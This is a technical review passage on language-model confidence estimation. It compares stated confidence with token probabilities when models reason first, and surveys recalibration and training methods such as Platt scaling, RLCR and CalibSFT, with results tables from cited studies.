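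## What happens to both measures when the model reasons before it answers?

Most of the experiments on the source of stated confidence used models that answered immediately. Many current models first write a trace, a chain of reasoning that can run to thousands of tokens. The trace changes what the answer's token probability measures and gives the model more information to use when it states its confidence.

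### The trace settles the answer in advance

Suppose a trace ends with "so the canal opened in 1869". The model then writes "1869" as its answer with a probability close to 1, because the date is already in the text. If the trace had ended with 1859, the model would have written "1859" just as readily. Wang, Ma and Liu make this dependence explicit in their formula for the token score, where $r$ is the trace:

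$$\text{conf} = \prod_{t=1}^{L} p(a_t \mid x, r, a_{<t})$$

This is the probability of the answer given one particular trace. The probability that the model gives answer $a$ to question $x$, whatever trace it writes, is an average over all possible traces, which a program can estimate from $N$ samples:

$$p(a \mid x) = \sum_r p(r \mid x)\,p(a \mid x, r) \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p(a \mid x, r_i)$$

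Take a multiple-choice question for which six of ten traces end in A and four end in B, and suppose the model gives the final letter a probability of 0.99 each time. The token score is 0.99 whichever trace the user happens to get. If the other 0.01 goes to A after the traces that end in B, the averaged probability of A is

$$\frac{6 \times 0.99 + 4 \times 0.01}{10} \approx 0.60.$$

This is almost exactly the share of traces that end in A, so a program could use sampling agreement, which means counting the answers, instead of token probabilities.

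The averaged probability need not match accuracy either. Nakkiran and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning breaks the good calibration of base models. *CALIBER* separates confidence before reasoning that the model can solve the question from confidence afterwards in the answer it reached. A trace that includes a check of the arithmetic may justify more confidence than the average of 0.60, but the final token can also get 0.99 after a careless trace.

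Sampling ten traces takes about ten times as many tokens as sampling one. At the average length of the GPQA responses in Müller and colleagues' study, ten traces would take about 24,000 tokens, and the estimate of 0.60 would still have a standard error of about 0.15. Generating the traces in parallel saves time but not computation.

*The Cost of Reasoning* (Welch, Konuk and Smith, 2026) measures how much reasoning harms the token score in models that answer questions about images. It uses the prediction rejection ratio, which is 1 when a score ranks every right answer above every wrong one and about 0 when it ranks them at random. The table shows the ratio for Qwen3-VL-8B without and with step-by-step reasoning. The middle score is a version of P(True) that uses the probability of "yes".

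| Question set | Answer-token probability | Probability of "yes" | Agreement among 10 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| MathVista (maths with images) | 0.432 → 0.219 | 0.473 → 0.557 | 0.345 → 0.684 |
| MMMU-Pro Vision (expert questions) | 0.450 → 0.123 | 0.380 → 0.409 | 0.107 → 0.434 |
| OK-VQA (general knowledge) | 0.525 → 0.241 | 0.465 → 0.441 | 0.436 → 0.478 |
| Oxford-IIIT Pet (animal breeds) | 0.710 → 0.231 | 0.709 → 0.314 | 0.525 → 0.264 |

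When the model reasoned first, the token score was the worst of the three measures on every dataset, even though accuracy rose on the first two. Sampling agreement improved on every dataset except the pet photographs, where reasoning did not improve the model's answers.

To test the explanation, Welch and colleagues took 3,900 OK-VQA traces that mentioned the final answer, masked each mention, and measured the answer's probability again. The token score's ratio rose from 0.141 to 0.475, close to the 0.498 the model had without reasoning. Masking the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.210. Longer traces tended to have lower confidence, so trace length does not explain the high scores.

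The token score can hold up better in text. Wang, Ma and Liu let their two Qwen3 models reason before answering questions from five sets. Each measure had the lower ECE in four of the ten cases, and they tied in the other two. Stated confidence had the higher AUROC in seven. For the 4-billion-parameter model on MMLU-Pro, stated confidence had an AUROC only 0.02 higher than the token score's, and both measures were overconfident, with ECEs of about 0.25.

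### Reasoning can improve stated confidence

A model also states its confidence after the trace, but the trace may contain doubts and rival answers as well as a conclusion. In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested whether reasoning first helps models state their confidence. They compared six reasoning versions of four models with ordinary instruction-tuned versions of the same models, all with about 32 billion parameters.

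Each model answered 1,000 questions from each of six sets: TriviaQA, NonambigQA (an unambiguous subset of Natural Questions), and the maths and non-maths parts of both MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA, a graduate-level multiple-choice test. Each model was prompted to work out an answer, reason about how sure it was, and choose one of ten confidence ranges, each labelled with a phrase.

The reasoning model had a lower ECE, a lower Brier score and a higher AUROC in 33 of the 36 comparisons. The table shows three of the pairs, with the ordinary model's result before the arrow.

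| Models | ECE, TriviaQA | AUROC, TriviaQA | ECE, NonambigQA | AUROC, NonambigQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 → R1-Distill-Qwen | 0.129 → 0.042 | 0.769 → 0.782 | 0.297 → 0.195 | 0.720 → 0.749 |
| GLM-4 → GLM-Z1 | 0.084 → 0.029 | 0.675 → 0.777 | 0.246 → 0.209 | 0.643 → 0.721 |
| EXAONE-3.5 → EXAONE-Deep | 0.130 → 0.104 | 0.749 → 0.763 | 0.302 → 0.288 | 0.721 → 0.743 |

Higher accuracy cannot explain these gains, because GLM-Z1 was better calibrated than GLM-4 on NonambigQA despite being 7 percentage points less accurate. The count of 33 may be slightly off. The published results for two of the reasoning models, QwQ and Qwen3 in thinking mode, are identical in every column, which suggests a copying error.

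Yoon and colleagues then edited R1-Distill-Qwen's traces and asked for its confidence again. With the full trace, its ECE on TriviaQA was 0.042. When they cut the alternatives and the backtracking, leaving a direct argument for the answer, ECE rose to 0.161, slightly worse than the 0.150 with no trace. Cutting only the part where the model discussed its own confidence raised ECE to just 0.063. So the useful part of the trace seems to be the other answers the model considers.

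Ordinary models benefited too. GLM-4's ECE on TriviaQA fell from 0.150 to 0.029 when its prompt included three examples of this kind of reasoning. Forcing reasoning models to keep reasoning after they had finished did not reliably improve calibration.

Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, tested R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which they call DeepSeek R1-32B, on 270 questions about facts and maths. They set a budget of reasoning tokens and added "Wait," whenever the model stopped early, to make it continue. For comparison, they computed semantic entropy from ten short answers without reasoning, which together used about as many tokens as a 200-token trace.

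| Method | Tokens per question | AUROC, all | AUROC, facts | AUROC, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, no reasoning | 15 | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| Stated confidence, 200-token trace | 223 | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| Semantic entropy | 218 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

Without a reasoning trace, the model was regularly overconfident, and its ratings barely separated right answers from wrong ones. A short trace improved the ratings a great deal on factual questions, although accuracy hardly changed (0.51 to 0.53). On maths, stated confidence needed about 3,500 tokens of reasoning to match semantic entropy. The two measures were also scored on different maths answers. The model got 56% right with the short trace, while the most common of its ten short answers was right only 25% of the time.

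These results concern discrimination, and the model was still overconfident when it was wrong. With up to 500 reasoning tokens, its stated confidence averaged about 95% for right answers and about 80% for wrong ones.

Podolak and Verma conclude that the model has no hidden confidence to report and has to explore possible answers first. This goes too far, because an AUROC of 0.66 on factual questions without a trace is better than chance, and Kumaran and colleagues found a stored evaluation of the answer in Gemma 3, which had not reasoned at all. Making a reasoning model answer without a trace is also an unusual test, because it was trained to write one. Podolak and Verma also say in their preprint that a second model, given only the trace, could produce equally reliable confidence scores, but they left this claim out of the published abstract.

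### Where reasoning models are still overconfident

*Thinking Out Loud* (Zeng, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) found a less favourable result on factual questions. It compared ordinary models with models trained to imitate reasoning traces, and with models that also had reinforcement learning. The table gives results for GPQA Diamond, where reasoning helps, and SimpleQA, where the model mostly either knows the fact or doesn't.

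| Model | Training | ECE, GPQA | ECE, SimpleQA | AUROC, SimpleQA | Accuracy, SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | Ordinary | 0.469 | 0.625 | 0.622 | 6.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Imitation | 0.244 | 0.719 | 0.613 | 5.7% |
| DeepCoder-14B | Imitation, then reinforcement | 0.225 | 0.705 | 0.632 | 5.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Ordinary | 0.411 | 0.623 | 0.615 | 5.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Imitation | 0.217 | 0.702 | 0.611 | 7.3% |
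| Skywork-32B | Imitation, then reinforcement | 0.174 | 0.624 | 0.615 | 6.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Ordinary | 0.354 | 0.515 | 0.695 | 21.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reinforcement | 0.082 | 0.324 | 0.705 | 29.7% |

Every reasoning model was better calibrated than its ordinary counterpart on GPQA. On SimpleQA, training to imitate reasoning traces made the smaller models more overconfident, while DeepSeek-R1 was much better calibrated than DeepSeek-V3. AUROC barely changed in any group, so the smaller models' confidence was too high but still separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as before.

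Both teams tested Qwen2.5-32B and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, so a difference in models cannot explain why only one team found an improvement on factual questions. The difficulty of the questions probably explains much of it. R1-Distill-Qwen answered 73% of TriviaQA questions correctly but only 7% of SimpleQA questions, and Yoon and colleagues found that it rarely stated confidence below 55%. A model that never states confidence below 55% and is right 7% of the time has an ECE of at least 0.48.

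The ordinary models also declined many more questions. Across SimpleQA and another factual test, FreshQA, Qwen2.5-32B left 2,492 unanswered and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B only 76. Zeng and colleagues computed ECE only on attempted questions, which favours a model that skips questions it can't answer correctly. On questions that both kinds of model attempted, the gap was smaller, but the ordinary 32B model still had the lower ECE, at 0.591 compared with 0.640 for the one trained on traces.

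The prompts also differed. Zeng and colleagues adapted SimpleQA's method, asking the model for its best guess and a confidence from 0% to 100%, and inviting it to reason first. Their prompt had no separate step for thinking about confidence, and it included a sample reply with a confidence of 80%. When they asked for the confidence in a second turn instead, DeepSeek-R1's ECE on SimpleQA rose from 0.324 to 0.551.

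SimpleQA and Humanity's Last Exam are common tests of stated confidence, which is often the only confidence measure available from a closed reasoning model. The questions are so hard that models get nearly all of them wrong, so calibration error on these tests mostly reflects how far a model lowers its confidence. A model with a large error could still be well calibrated on the easier questions that people usually ask.

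Some studies that report overconfidence tested only reasoning models, so their results don't show whether reasoning made the overconfidence worse. In 2026, Wang, Luo and colleagues sampled ten responses to each of a large set of maths problems from Qwen3-8B, Gemma 4 E2B and OLMo 3 7B. Fewer than 5% of the responses included a stated confidence below 0.5, and stated confidence was high for wrong answers too.

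*Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) varied the amount of reasoning in models such as o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It found that deeper reasoning made the models more overconfident, especially on questions they got wrong. But extra reasoning corrects some mistakes, and the remaining ones may be those the model was already most confident about. Average confidence in wrong answers could therefore rise even if the model became no more confident about any single question.

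Calibration is also poor on forecasting questions. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) used questions from a prediction market and found that GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting was worse calibrated than simpler models. The paper suggests that a long trace may accumulate arguments for the model's initial guess. This explanation is speculative, but it fits the experiment in which one-sided traces made R1-Distill-Qwen overconfident. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) cites a similar result from Lacombe and colleagues, who gave models larger reasoning budgets and saw accuracy fall sharply while confidence stayed high.

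More reasoning had the opposite effect in *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* (2025), which used tasks with many correct solutions. As the tasks got harder, models that wrote long traces became less confident, while models that wrote short ones stayed just as confident and found a smaller share of the solutions. The number of tokens seems to matter less than whether the model uses them to explore alternatives.

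### Reasoning about every possible answer

Wang, Ma and Liu make the model consider alternatives by asking for a probability for every possible answer rather than a single confidence score. The probabilities must add up to 1, so on a four-option question, a model that favours C but gives B 30% can give C at most 70%. For open-ended questions, the model lists the candidates it can come up with and assigns the remaining probability to "None of the above".

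The researchers compared this with an ordinary request for one number on MMLU-Pro, HotpotQA and three medical sets. MedQA and MedXpertQA are multiple-choice, and MedCaseReasoning requires a diagnosis. The table shows ECE with one number and then with the full distribution.

| Question set | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 0.053 → 0.073 | 0.029 → 0.096 | 0.224 → 0.044 |
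| MMLU-Pro | 0.172 → 0.045 | 0.120 → 0.059 | 0.243 → 0.091 |
| MedXpertQA | 0.564 → 0.290 | 0.573 → 0.275 | 0.808 → 0.472 |
| HotpotQA | 0.290 → 0.170 | 0.287 → 0.116 | 0.647 → 0.322 |
| MedCaseReasoning | 0.263 → 0.030 | 0.283 → 0.071 | 0.612 → 0.340 |

Asking for a probability distribution lowered ECE except for the two stronger models on MedQA. GPT-4.1 answered 94% of those questions correctly, so it had little overconfidence to remove, and spreading probability over the other options probably made it underconfident. AUROC rose for all three models on all five datasets, so besides lowering confidence, the method made it better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Accuracy changed little.

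The model writes more tokens when asked for a distribution than when asked for one number, but far fewer than it would for ten traces. The gain came from requiring a distribution, not from a longer prompt with detailed instructions on how to reason about confidence. The models were still much too confident on the hardest questions. GPT-4.1 answered 40% of the MedXpertQA questions correctly, and its ECE was 0.29 even after it had assigned a probability to every option.

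## Can either measure be corrected, and can the two be combined?

Verbalised and token-probability confidence are both usually too high. Recalibration can correct either one without changing the model, while further training changes the scores the model produces. Recalibration takes much less compute but does little to improve discrimination, which training can sometimes improve.

### Platt scaling and isotonic regression

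Suppose a model states 80%, 90% and 95% on 100 answers each, and gets 50, 70 and 60 of them right. Platt scaling fits a smooth curve with two parameters to these results:

$$g(c) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a\,\text{logit}(c) + b)}}, \qquad \text{logit}(c) = \log\frac{c}{1-c}.$$

The best fit here is $a = 0.28$ and $b = -0.2$, which turns the three stated values into 0.55, 0.60 and 0.65. A stated 100% has an infinite logit, so a program has to cap it just below 1 before applying the correction.

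Isotonic regression assumes only that accuracy does not fall as stated confidence rises. In the example, 80% becomes 0.50. The accuracies at 90% and 95% are in the wrong order, so the method merges them and both become 0.65. It can fit any rising curve, but it needs more labelled answers to do so reliably.

Platt scaling does not change the ranking of the answers if $a$ is positive, because the curve $g$ is then strictly increasing. Keeping every answer with $g(c) \geq \tau$ is the same as keeping every answer with $c \geq g^{-1}(\tau)$. AUROC and the accuracy-rejection curve therefore stay the same, and only the threshold values change.

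Isotonic regression can change the ranking, but only by creating ties. In the example, merging 90% and 95% raises AUROC from 0.55 to 0.57, because AUROC counts a tied pair as half and a wrongly ordered pair as zero. If the two values were in the wrong order only because of noise in the labelled answers, merging them discards a real distinction. Isotonic regression can also bring ECE close to zero while AUROC stays near chance, as it did for GPT-4o's confidence phrases.

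### What recalibration does for small models

*Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (Shen, 2026) tested these methods on the stated confidence of 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The questions came from ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA. For each of the 22 pairings of model and question set, Shen fitted the corrections on 200 questions and evaluated them on the rest. The table shows five pairings.

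| Model and question set | Accuracy | ECE, raw | ECE, temperature | ECE, Platt | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, TruthfulQA | 22.4% | 0.631 | 0.283 | 0.060 | 0.477 |
| Gemma 3 1B, ARC | 25.5% | 0.687 | 0.262 | 0.030 | 0.516 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ARC | 75.8% | 0.164 | 0.114 | 0.027 | 0.538 |
| Gemma 3 12B, ARC | 89.2% | 0.068 | 0.050 | 0.051 | 0.509 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, TruthfulQA | 78.5% | 0.129 | 0.119 | 0.071 | 0.629 |

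Temperature scaling fails on the weakest models because it cannot move a score across 0.5. Shen turns this into a lower bound. If every stated confidence is above 0.5 and accuracy is below it, then at any temperature

$$\text{ECE} > 0.5 - \text{accuracy}.$$

For Qwen2.5-0.5B on TruthfulQA, the bound is 0.276 and the measured ECE was 0.283. In eight pairings, the best temperature was 100, the highest value allowed. Shen reports that the ECE in all eight was within one percentage point of the predicted bound. But by the published accuracies, five were within a point of $0.5 - \text{accuracy}$ and the other three were 1.5 to 3 points above it, possibly because a temperature of 100 still leaves a stated confidence of 100% slightly above one half.

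Platt scaling lowered ECE in 21 of the 22 pairings. It beat temperature scaling in 15 pairings, most clearly where accuracy was low, although the paper's text states that it did so in all 22. But AUROC was between 0.47 and 0.66 throughout. Gemma 3 1B had an ECE of 0.030 on ARC, probably because its scores were all close to its accuracy of about 25%, which would make them nearly as uninformative as a constant. Isotonic regression had similar ECEs, but it reduced the number of distinct values from an average of 20 to five, and sometimes to one.

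Shen also looked for thresholds that would keep the error rate among accepted answers below a chosen maximum. The error rate on 200 questions may be low by luck, so the method uses an upper confidence limit on the rate instead. If 20 of 200 accepted answers are wrong, the observed rate is 10%, but the 95% upper limit is about 14%, and testing several thresholds raises it further. With a maximum of 20%, only three of the 22 pairings had an acceptable threshold, all with the 7- or 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models. With a maximum of 10%, none did. Qwen2.5-14B was wrong on only 8% of the ARC test questions, so the obstacle there was the small number of labelled examples.

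In the version of TruthfulQA that Shen used, the correct option came first in all 817 questions, so a model that always chose A would have scored 100%. Shen shuffled the options before testing, but the problem affects other studies too.

### Recovering logits from a stated distribution

A model can also state a probability for every possible label, such as 0.95 for "positive" and 0.05 for "negative". Temperature scaling works on logits, and a program that treats these probabilities as logits applies the softmax a second time, which flattens them. The 0.95 becomes 0.71, and even a stated probability of 1 becomes only 0.73, or 0.04 if there are 60 labels.

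Wang, Szarvas and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Verbalized Probabilities for Large Language Models*, showed that this misleads the fitted temperature. On film reviews, a model's stated probabilities were too high, which calls for a temperature above 1, but the best temperature after the extra softmax was 0.31. Their remedy, the inverse softmax, recovers usable logits by taking logarithms:

$$z_i = \log p_i + C.$$

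Any constant $C$ gives the same result because the softmax depends only on differences between logits. Dividing these logits by $T$ and applying the softmax also normalises stated distributions that do not add up to 1. A stated probability of zero has no finite logarithm, so a small positive value must replace it.

On a six-way emotion task, the method lowered the ECE of Mixtral, an open model, from 0.169 to 0.049. Claude 3 Sonnet was underconfident on film reviews, and a temperature of 0.64 lowered its ECE from 0.052 to 0.010. Newer models have replaced both, but the calculation applies to any probability distribution that a model states.

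### Recalibrating token probabilities

A single temperature of 2.5 largely corrected the calibration of the option-letter probabilities from Kadavath and colleagues' RLHF model. A single temperature works less well for free text, where most tokens are grammar or filler rather than part of the answer. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, added a small network that predicts a separate temperature for each token from the model's activations.

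The network that sets the temperature was trained on general instructions and responses. When the language model's most likely next token matched the response, the training target was that token. Otherwise, the target was a uniform distribution over the vocabulary, which teaches the network to raise the temperature where the model tends to be wrong.

Varying the temperature reduced ECE on MMLU from 0.298 to 0.125 for Llama 2 7B Chat, compared with 0.270 for a single temperature fitted on the same data. On TruthfulQA, ECE fell from 0.507 to 0.197. A varying temperature can also change how answers rank by confidence, for better or worse. For Llama 2 13B Chat on TriviaQA, ECE fell from 0.150 to 0.061 but the Brier score stayed at 0.200, so the new scores probably separated right answers from wrong ones less well.

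A more recent approach needs no labelled answers. Base models tend to be well calibrated, so this approach runs a post-trained model and its base model on the same unlabelled questions and picks the temperature that brings the post-trained model's probabilities closest to the base model's. DACA, an earlier version of this idea, uses only the questions on which both models give the same answer. When they disagree, the base model may have given the post-trained model's answer a low probability because it is less accurate, and matching that probability would make the post-trained model underconfident.

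*Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also uses the cases where the two models disagree. Its method, Dual-Align, compares the option each model ranks highest at each layer to find where the two diverge. From that layer on, it matches the models on how evenly each one's support for its own answer is spread across the layers. The method still fits a single temperature, and the base model is not needed after fitting.

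| Model | ECE, raw | DACA | Dual-Align | Temperature fitted on labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.108 | 0.078 | 0.029 | 0.015 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.167 | 0.051 | 0.024 | 0.023 |

Dual-Align performed almost as well as the version with labels. It requires a published base model that is well calibrated on the questions being asked. Luo and colleagues focus on multiple-choice questions with lettered options, where base models are most likely to be well calibrated.

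### Teaching GPT-3 to state a probability

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, trained the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 to state its confidence in its answers to simple arithmetic questions, instead of correcting the stated number afterwards. GPT-3 was unreliable at arithmetic and made different mistakes from people, so it could not do well by imitating them.

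*Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* sorted addition and subtraction problems into narrow types by operation, number of digits and format, and measured GPT-3's accuracy on 100 problems of each type. That accuracy became the training label for every problem of the type. If GPT-3 got 19% of one type right, it learned to write "19%" after every answer to a problem of that type, including the right ones. The training set had about 10,000 examples, and training did not change the answers.

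Lin and colleagues then tested the model on two new kinds of question. "Multiply-divide" questions were somewhat harder than those in training. "Multi-answer" questions, such as naming any prime number below 208, had many right answers and were much easier, with a median accuracy of 65% compared with 21% in training. They compared stated confidence with the untrained model's length-normalised answer probability and with a version of P(True) trained on the same problems. The constant is the single value that scored best on the training set. Calibration error here resembles ECE, with an equal number of answers in each bin.

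| Score | Brier, multi-answer | Calibration error, multi-answer | Brier, multiply-divide | Calibration error, multiply-divide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, trained | 0.220 | 0.164 | 0.155 | 0.190 |
| Answer's token probability | 0.374 | 0.337 | 0.104 | 0.094 |
| Probability of "True", trained | 0.337 | 0.384 | 0.117 | 0.071 |
| Constant | 0.341 | 0.311 | 0.153 | 0.085 |

Stated confidence did best on multi-answer questions, where the token probability is split among many right answers. On multiply-divide questions, both token-based scores and the constant beat stated confidence.

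Lin and colleagues also asked whether GPT-3 had simply learned to write out its token probabilities. They argue that it had not, for two reasons. Stated confidence scored better than the answer's token probability on multi-answer questions, and the performance of the two measures correlated only modestly across types of multiply-divide problem. The correlation is the better evidence, because a model that had learned to rescale its token probabilities could also have scored better than the raw probabilities.

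A further test compared GPT-3 with a simple statistical model that used only the operation, the number of digits and the format. GPT-3's Brier score was clearly better on multiply-divide questions (0.127 against 0.177) but barely better on multi-answer ones (0.290 against 0.297). These GPT-3 scores differ from those in the paper's main results. Much of what GPT-3 had learned about multi-answer questions could therefore have been a rule about which problems look hard.

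### From a scoring rule to a loss or a reward

Group accuracy is a crude label, because it gives an easy problem the same target as a hard one of the same type. The Brier score avoids this, needing only whether each answer was right. If an answer has a probability $\eta$ of being right and the model states $p$, the expected Brier loss is

$$\begin{aligned}\mathbb{E}[(p-y)^2] &= \eta(1-p)^2 + (1-\eta)p^2 \\ &= (p-\eta)^2 + \eta(1-\eta).\end{aligned}$$

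The second term does not depend on $p$, so the loss is lowest at $p = \eta$.

A model writes a token, not a number, and a loss needs something it can adjust smoothly. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, use the probabilities $q_i$ that the model gives to the possible confidence values from 0 to 100, and average the Brier loss over them:

$$\ell(q, y) = \sum_{i=0}^{100} q_i\left(y - \frac{i}{100}\right)^2.$$

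Suppose a model gives a wrong answer, then writes "90" as its confidence with probability 0.7 and "50" with probability 0.3. Its expected loss is $0.7 \times 0.81 + 0.3 \times 0.25 = 0.642$, and shifting probability to "50" lowers it. Li and colleagues prove that the expected loss is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the value nearest $\eta$. Digit weighting would then give the same confidence as the number the model writes.

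Three models were trained on HotpotQA and tested on its separate evaluation questions and on four other question sets. The table gives ECE before and after training.

| Question set | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (evaluation questions) | 0.480 → 0.041 | 0.631 → 0.421 | 0.677 → 0.103 |
| TriviaQA | 0.190 → 0.039 | 0.430 → 0.355 | 0.372 → 0.174 |
| GSM8K | 0.190 → 0.128 | 0.131 → 0.130 | 0.293 → 0.213 |
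| StrategyQA (multi-step yes-or-no questions) | 0.147 → 0.139 | 0.220 → 0.182 | 0.281 → 0.182 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.377 → 0.196 | 0.479 → 0.348 | 0.575 → 0.272 |

The gains carried over best to trivia, and Qwen2.5 7B remained badly calibrated even on new questions from HotpotQA. AUROC also improved, including when models trained only on percentages expressed confidence as "high", "medium" or "low".

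In reinforcement learning, the same rule can serve as a reward. Damani and colleagues do this in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2026) with a method called RLCR, which Wang, Luo and colleagues describe and test. If $z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $c$ is the stated confidence, the reward is

$$R = z - (c - z)^2.$$

The first term gives the model an incentive to answer correctly. With the second term alone, a model could earn the maximum reward by giving an obviously wrong answer and stating 0% confidence. With both terms, a model that states its true probability of being correct, $\eta$, has an expected reward of $\eta - \eta(1-\eta) = \eta^2$, which rises with $\eta$.

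### Widening the range of stated values first

Training can only compare the rewards for confidence values that the model produces. If a model writes "95%" after nearly every answer, training provides little information about the reward for "30%". Wang, Luo and colleagues prove that the pressure to change a confidence value's probability is at most that probability times the gap between the highest and lowest expected rewards for any value. For a value with a 1% chance of appearing, the limit is a hundredth of that gap. They say this is why RLCR lowered Qwen3-8B's ECE during training but did not raise its AUROC.

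The proposed remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of imitation training before reinforcement learning. It samples 50 responses to each maths problem and gives each response a target confidence halfway between the problem's success rate and the response's own correctness (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If the model solves a problem 40% of the time, right responses get 0.7 and wrong ones 0.2, so the average target is $0.4 \times 0.7 + 0.6 \times 0.2 = 0.4$, the success rate. CalibSFT then selects equal numbers of responses at each target value. It trains the model on the confidence in all the selected responses, but on the reasoning only in the right ones.

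The table shows averages for Qwen3-8B on eight maths sets, similar to the training problems, and eight sets of general questions.

| Training | ECE, maths | AUROC, maths | ECE, general | AUROC, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 0.344 | 0.719 | 0.469 | 0.657 |
| Reward for right answers only | 0.315 | 0.732 | 0.515 | 0.642 |
| CalibSFT only | 0.142 | 0.799 | 0.255 | 0.612 |
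| RLCR only | 0.145 | 0.824 | 0.312 | 0.694 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 0.086 | 0.863 | 0.182 | 0.713 |

CalibSFT also lowered average ECE and raised average AUROC with four other confidence rewards, without reducing average accuracy. ECE fell in 61 of the 80 combinations of reward and question set. On DROP, a reading-comprehension set, one model had an ECE of only 0.023 because its confidence scores clustered near its accuracy. Starting from CalibSFT raised that model's AUROC from 0.59 to 0.76 but also raised its ECE to 0.136.

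CalibSFT also reduced calibration error with two other ways of computing the score. The first, which the paper calls token probability, is a form of digit weighting, and its ECE on maths fell from 0.150 to 0.101. The second, which the paper calls self-consistency, averages the stated confidence of the responses that gave the most common answer, and its ECE fell from 0.176 to 0.097. Both scores start from the model's stated confidence, so these results do not show whether CalibSFT improves scores based only on the probabilities of the answer's own tokens or on agreement between sampled answers.

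The main computational burden is sampling. Collecting 50 responses per problem took about 147 GPU-hours, more than the 127 for RLCR itself, though other training runs can reuse the responses. Collecting ten per problem took about 32 GPU-hours.

### Putting repeated samples into one stated number

Cacioli tried a less demanding form of training on Gemma 3 4B, whose stated confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. For each of 2,000 TriviaQA questions, Cacioli sampled ten answers and set a target confidence based on how many were right, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. The aim was to teach the model to state that confidence after answering only once.

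The preregistered plan kept only the questions on which the model's most common answer was right, so that the model would not learn wrong answers. The plan failed, with AUROC falling from 0.554 to 0.509 and accuracy from 57% to 50%. The filter had removed almost every question with a low confidence target, so the model learned to state 95% confidence regardless of the question.

Cacioli then trained on all 2,000 questions, a change made after seeing the first result. AUROC on new TriviaQA questions rose to 0.774, higher than the 0.701 for the untrained model's first-token entropy. A control trained on the same answers with shuffled targets stayed at 0.501. But accuracy still fell to 50%, and nearly every stated value was either 5% or 95%. Answers given 5% were right 22% of the time and those given 95% were right 77% of the time, for an ECE of about 0.18. Platt scaling could correct most of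 this calibration error because the two groups differ so much in accuracy.

This is described in the study as distilling self-consistency, but the targets are based on how many of the sampled answers are correct, not how many agree. A model that gave the same wrong answer ten times would have perfect sampling agreement but a target of 5%. The reported AUROC of 0.999 for the ten samples therefore depends on the answer key, and sampling agreement alone can't be expected to match it in practice.

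### Combining the two signals

The most direct combination extends Platt scaling to two inputs, the stated confidence $c_s$ and the token score $c_t$:

$$g(c_s, c_t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a_s\,\text{logit}(c_s) + a_t\,\text{logit}(c_t) + b)}}.$$

Combining the two scores can improve the ranking of answers, unlike correcting one score. If a model states 95% confidence in two answers with token scores of 0.9 and 0.5, the combined score can separate them.

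How much combining the two scores helps depends on whether each contains information about correctness that the other lacks. In Kumaran's tests of multiple-choice questions without reasoning, stated confidence added almost no such information, so combining them would have helped little. But for the five OpenAI models that Tao and colleagues tested, stated confidence ranked answers better than logit-based confidence did. This favours recalibrating the stated score, which would keep its ranking, before trying to combine the two.

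A model can also be trained to state its token probability or its sampling agreement. Wang, Luo and colleagues compared these training targets on a shared set of Qwen3-8B responses to maths problems. The token target was the geometric mean of the token probabilities over the whole response, which hardly distinguished right responses from wrong ones (AUROC 0.52). The agreement target was the share of ten responses with similar embeddings, and they used only right responses for this target, following an earlier method.

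| Training target | AUROC after training | Brier score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability of the response | 0.747 | 0.242 |
| Agreement among ten responses | 0.577 | 0.394 |
| Success rate on the problem | 0.735 | 0.192 |
| Success rate and correctness (CalibSFT) | 0.797 | 0.177 |

The targets that used the answer key had the lower Brier scores. A model taught to copy another of its own scores also copies that score's errors, and neither of the two scores used here can be measured well on a long response.

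### Transfer to new tasks

A recalibration map turns a stated 95% into the same number on every task, so it fails when the accuracy behind that 95% changes. Shen found that the best temperature for Qwen2.5-7B was 0.97 on ARC and 8.94 on TruthfulQA, which shows how much that accuracy can change. Across the 14 pairings of model and question set where temperature scaling was workable, the average ECE was 0.157 with one shared temperature and 0.155 with one temperature per question set. Fitting a separate temperature for each pairing cut it to 0.072.

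Thresholds transfer just as badly from one task to another. Shen chose thresholds on ARC that kept errors to 20% and applied them to TruthfulQA, where all five models tested exceeded that limit. Llama 3.1 8B kept 96% of its answers and got about half of them wrong. Recalibrating on each task cut Gemma 3 12B's excess over the limit from 12.6 percentage points to 0.9, but also cut the share of questions it answered from 99% to 35%. Recalibrating did not help Llama 3.1 8B, whose stated confidence hardly separated right answers from wrong ones on either task.

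Training transfers better, but the model also keeps the level of confidence that suited its training questions. GPT-3 learned from arithmetic it usually got wrong, and was underconfident on the easier multi-answer questions. Qwen3-8B trained with CalibSFT and RLCR was overconfident on open-ended factual questions from Natural Questions. It answered 24% of them correctly, and its ECE was still 0.31, down from 0.52 with RLCR alone.
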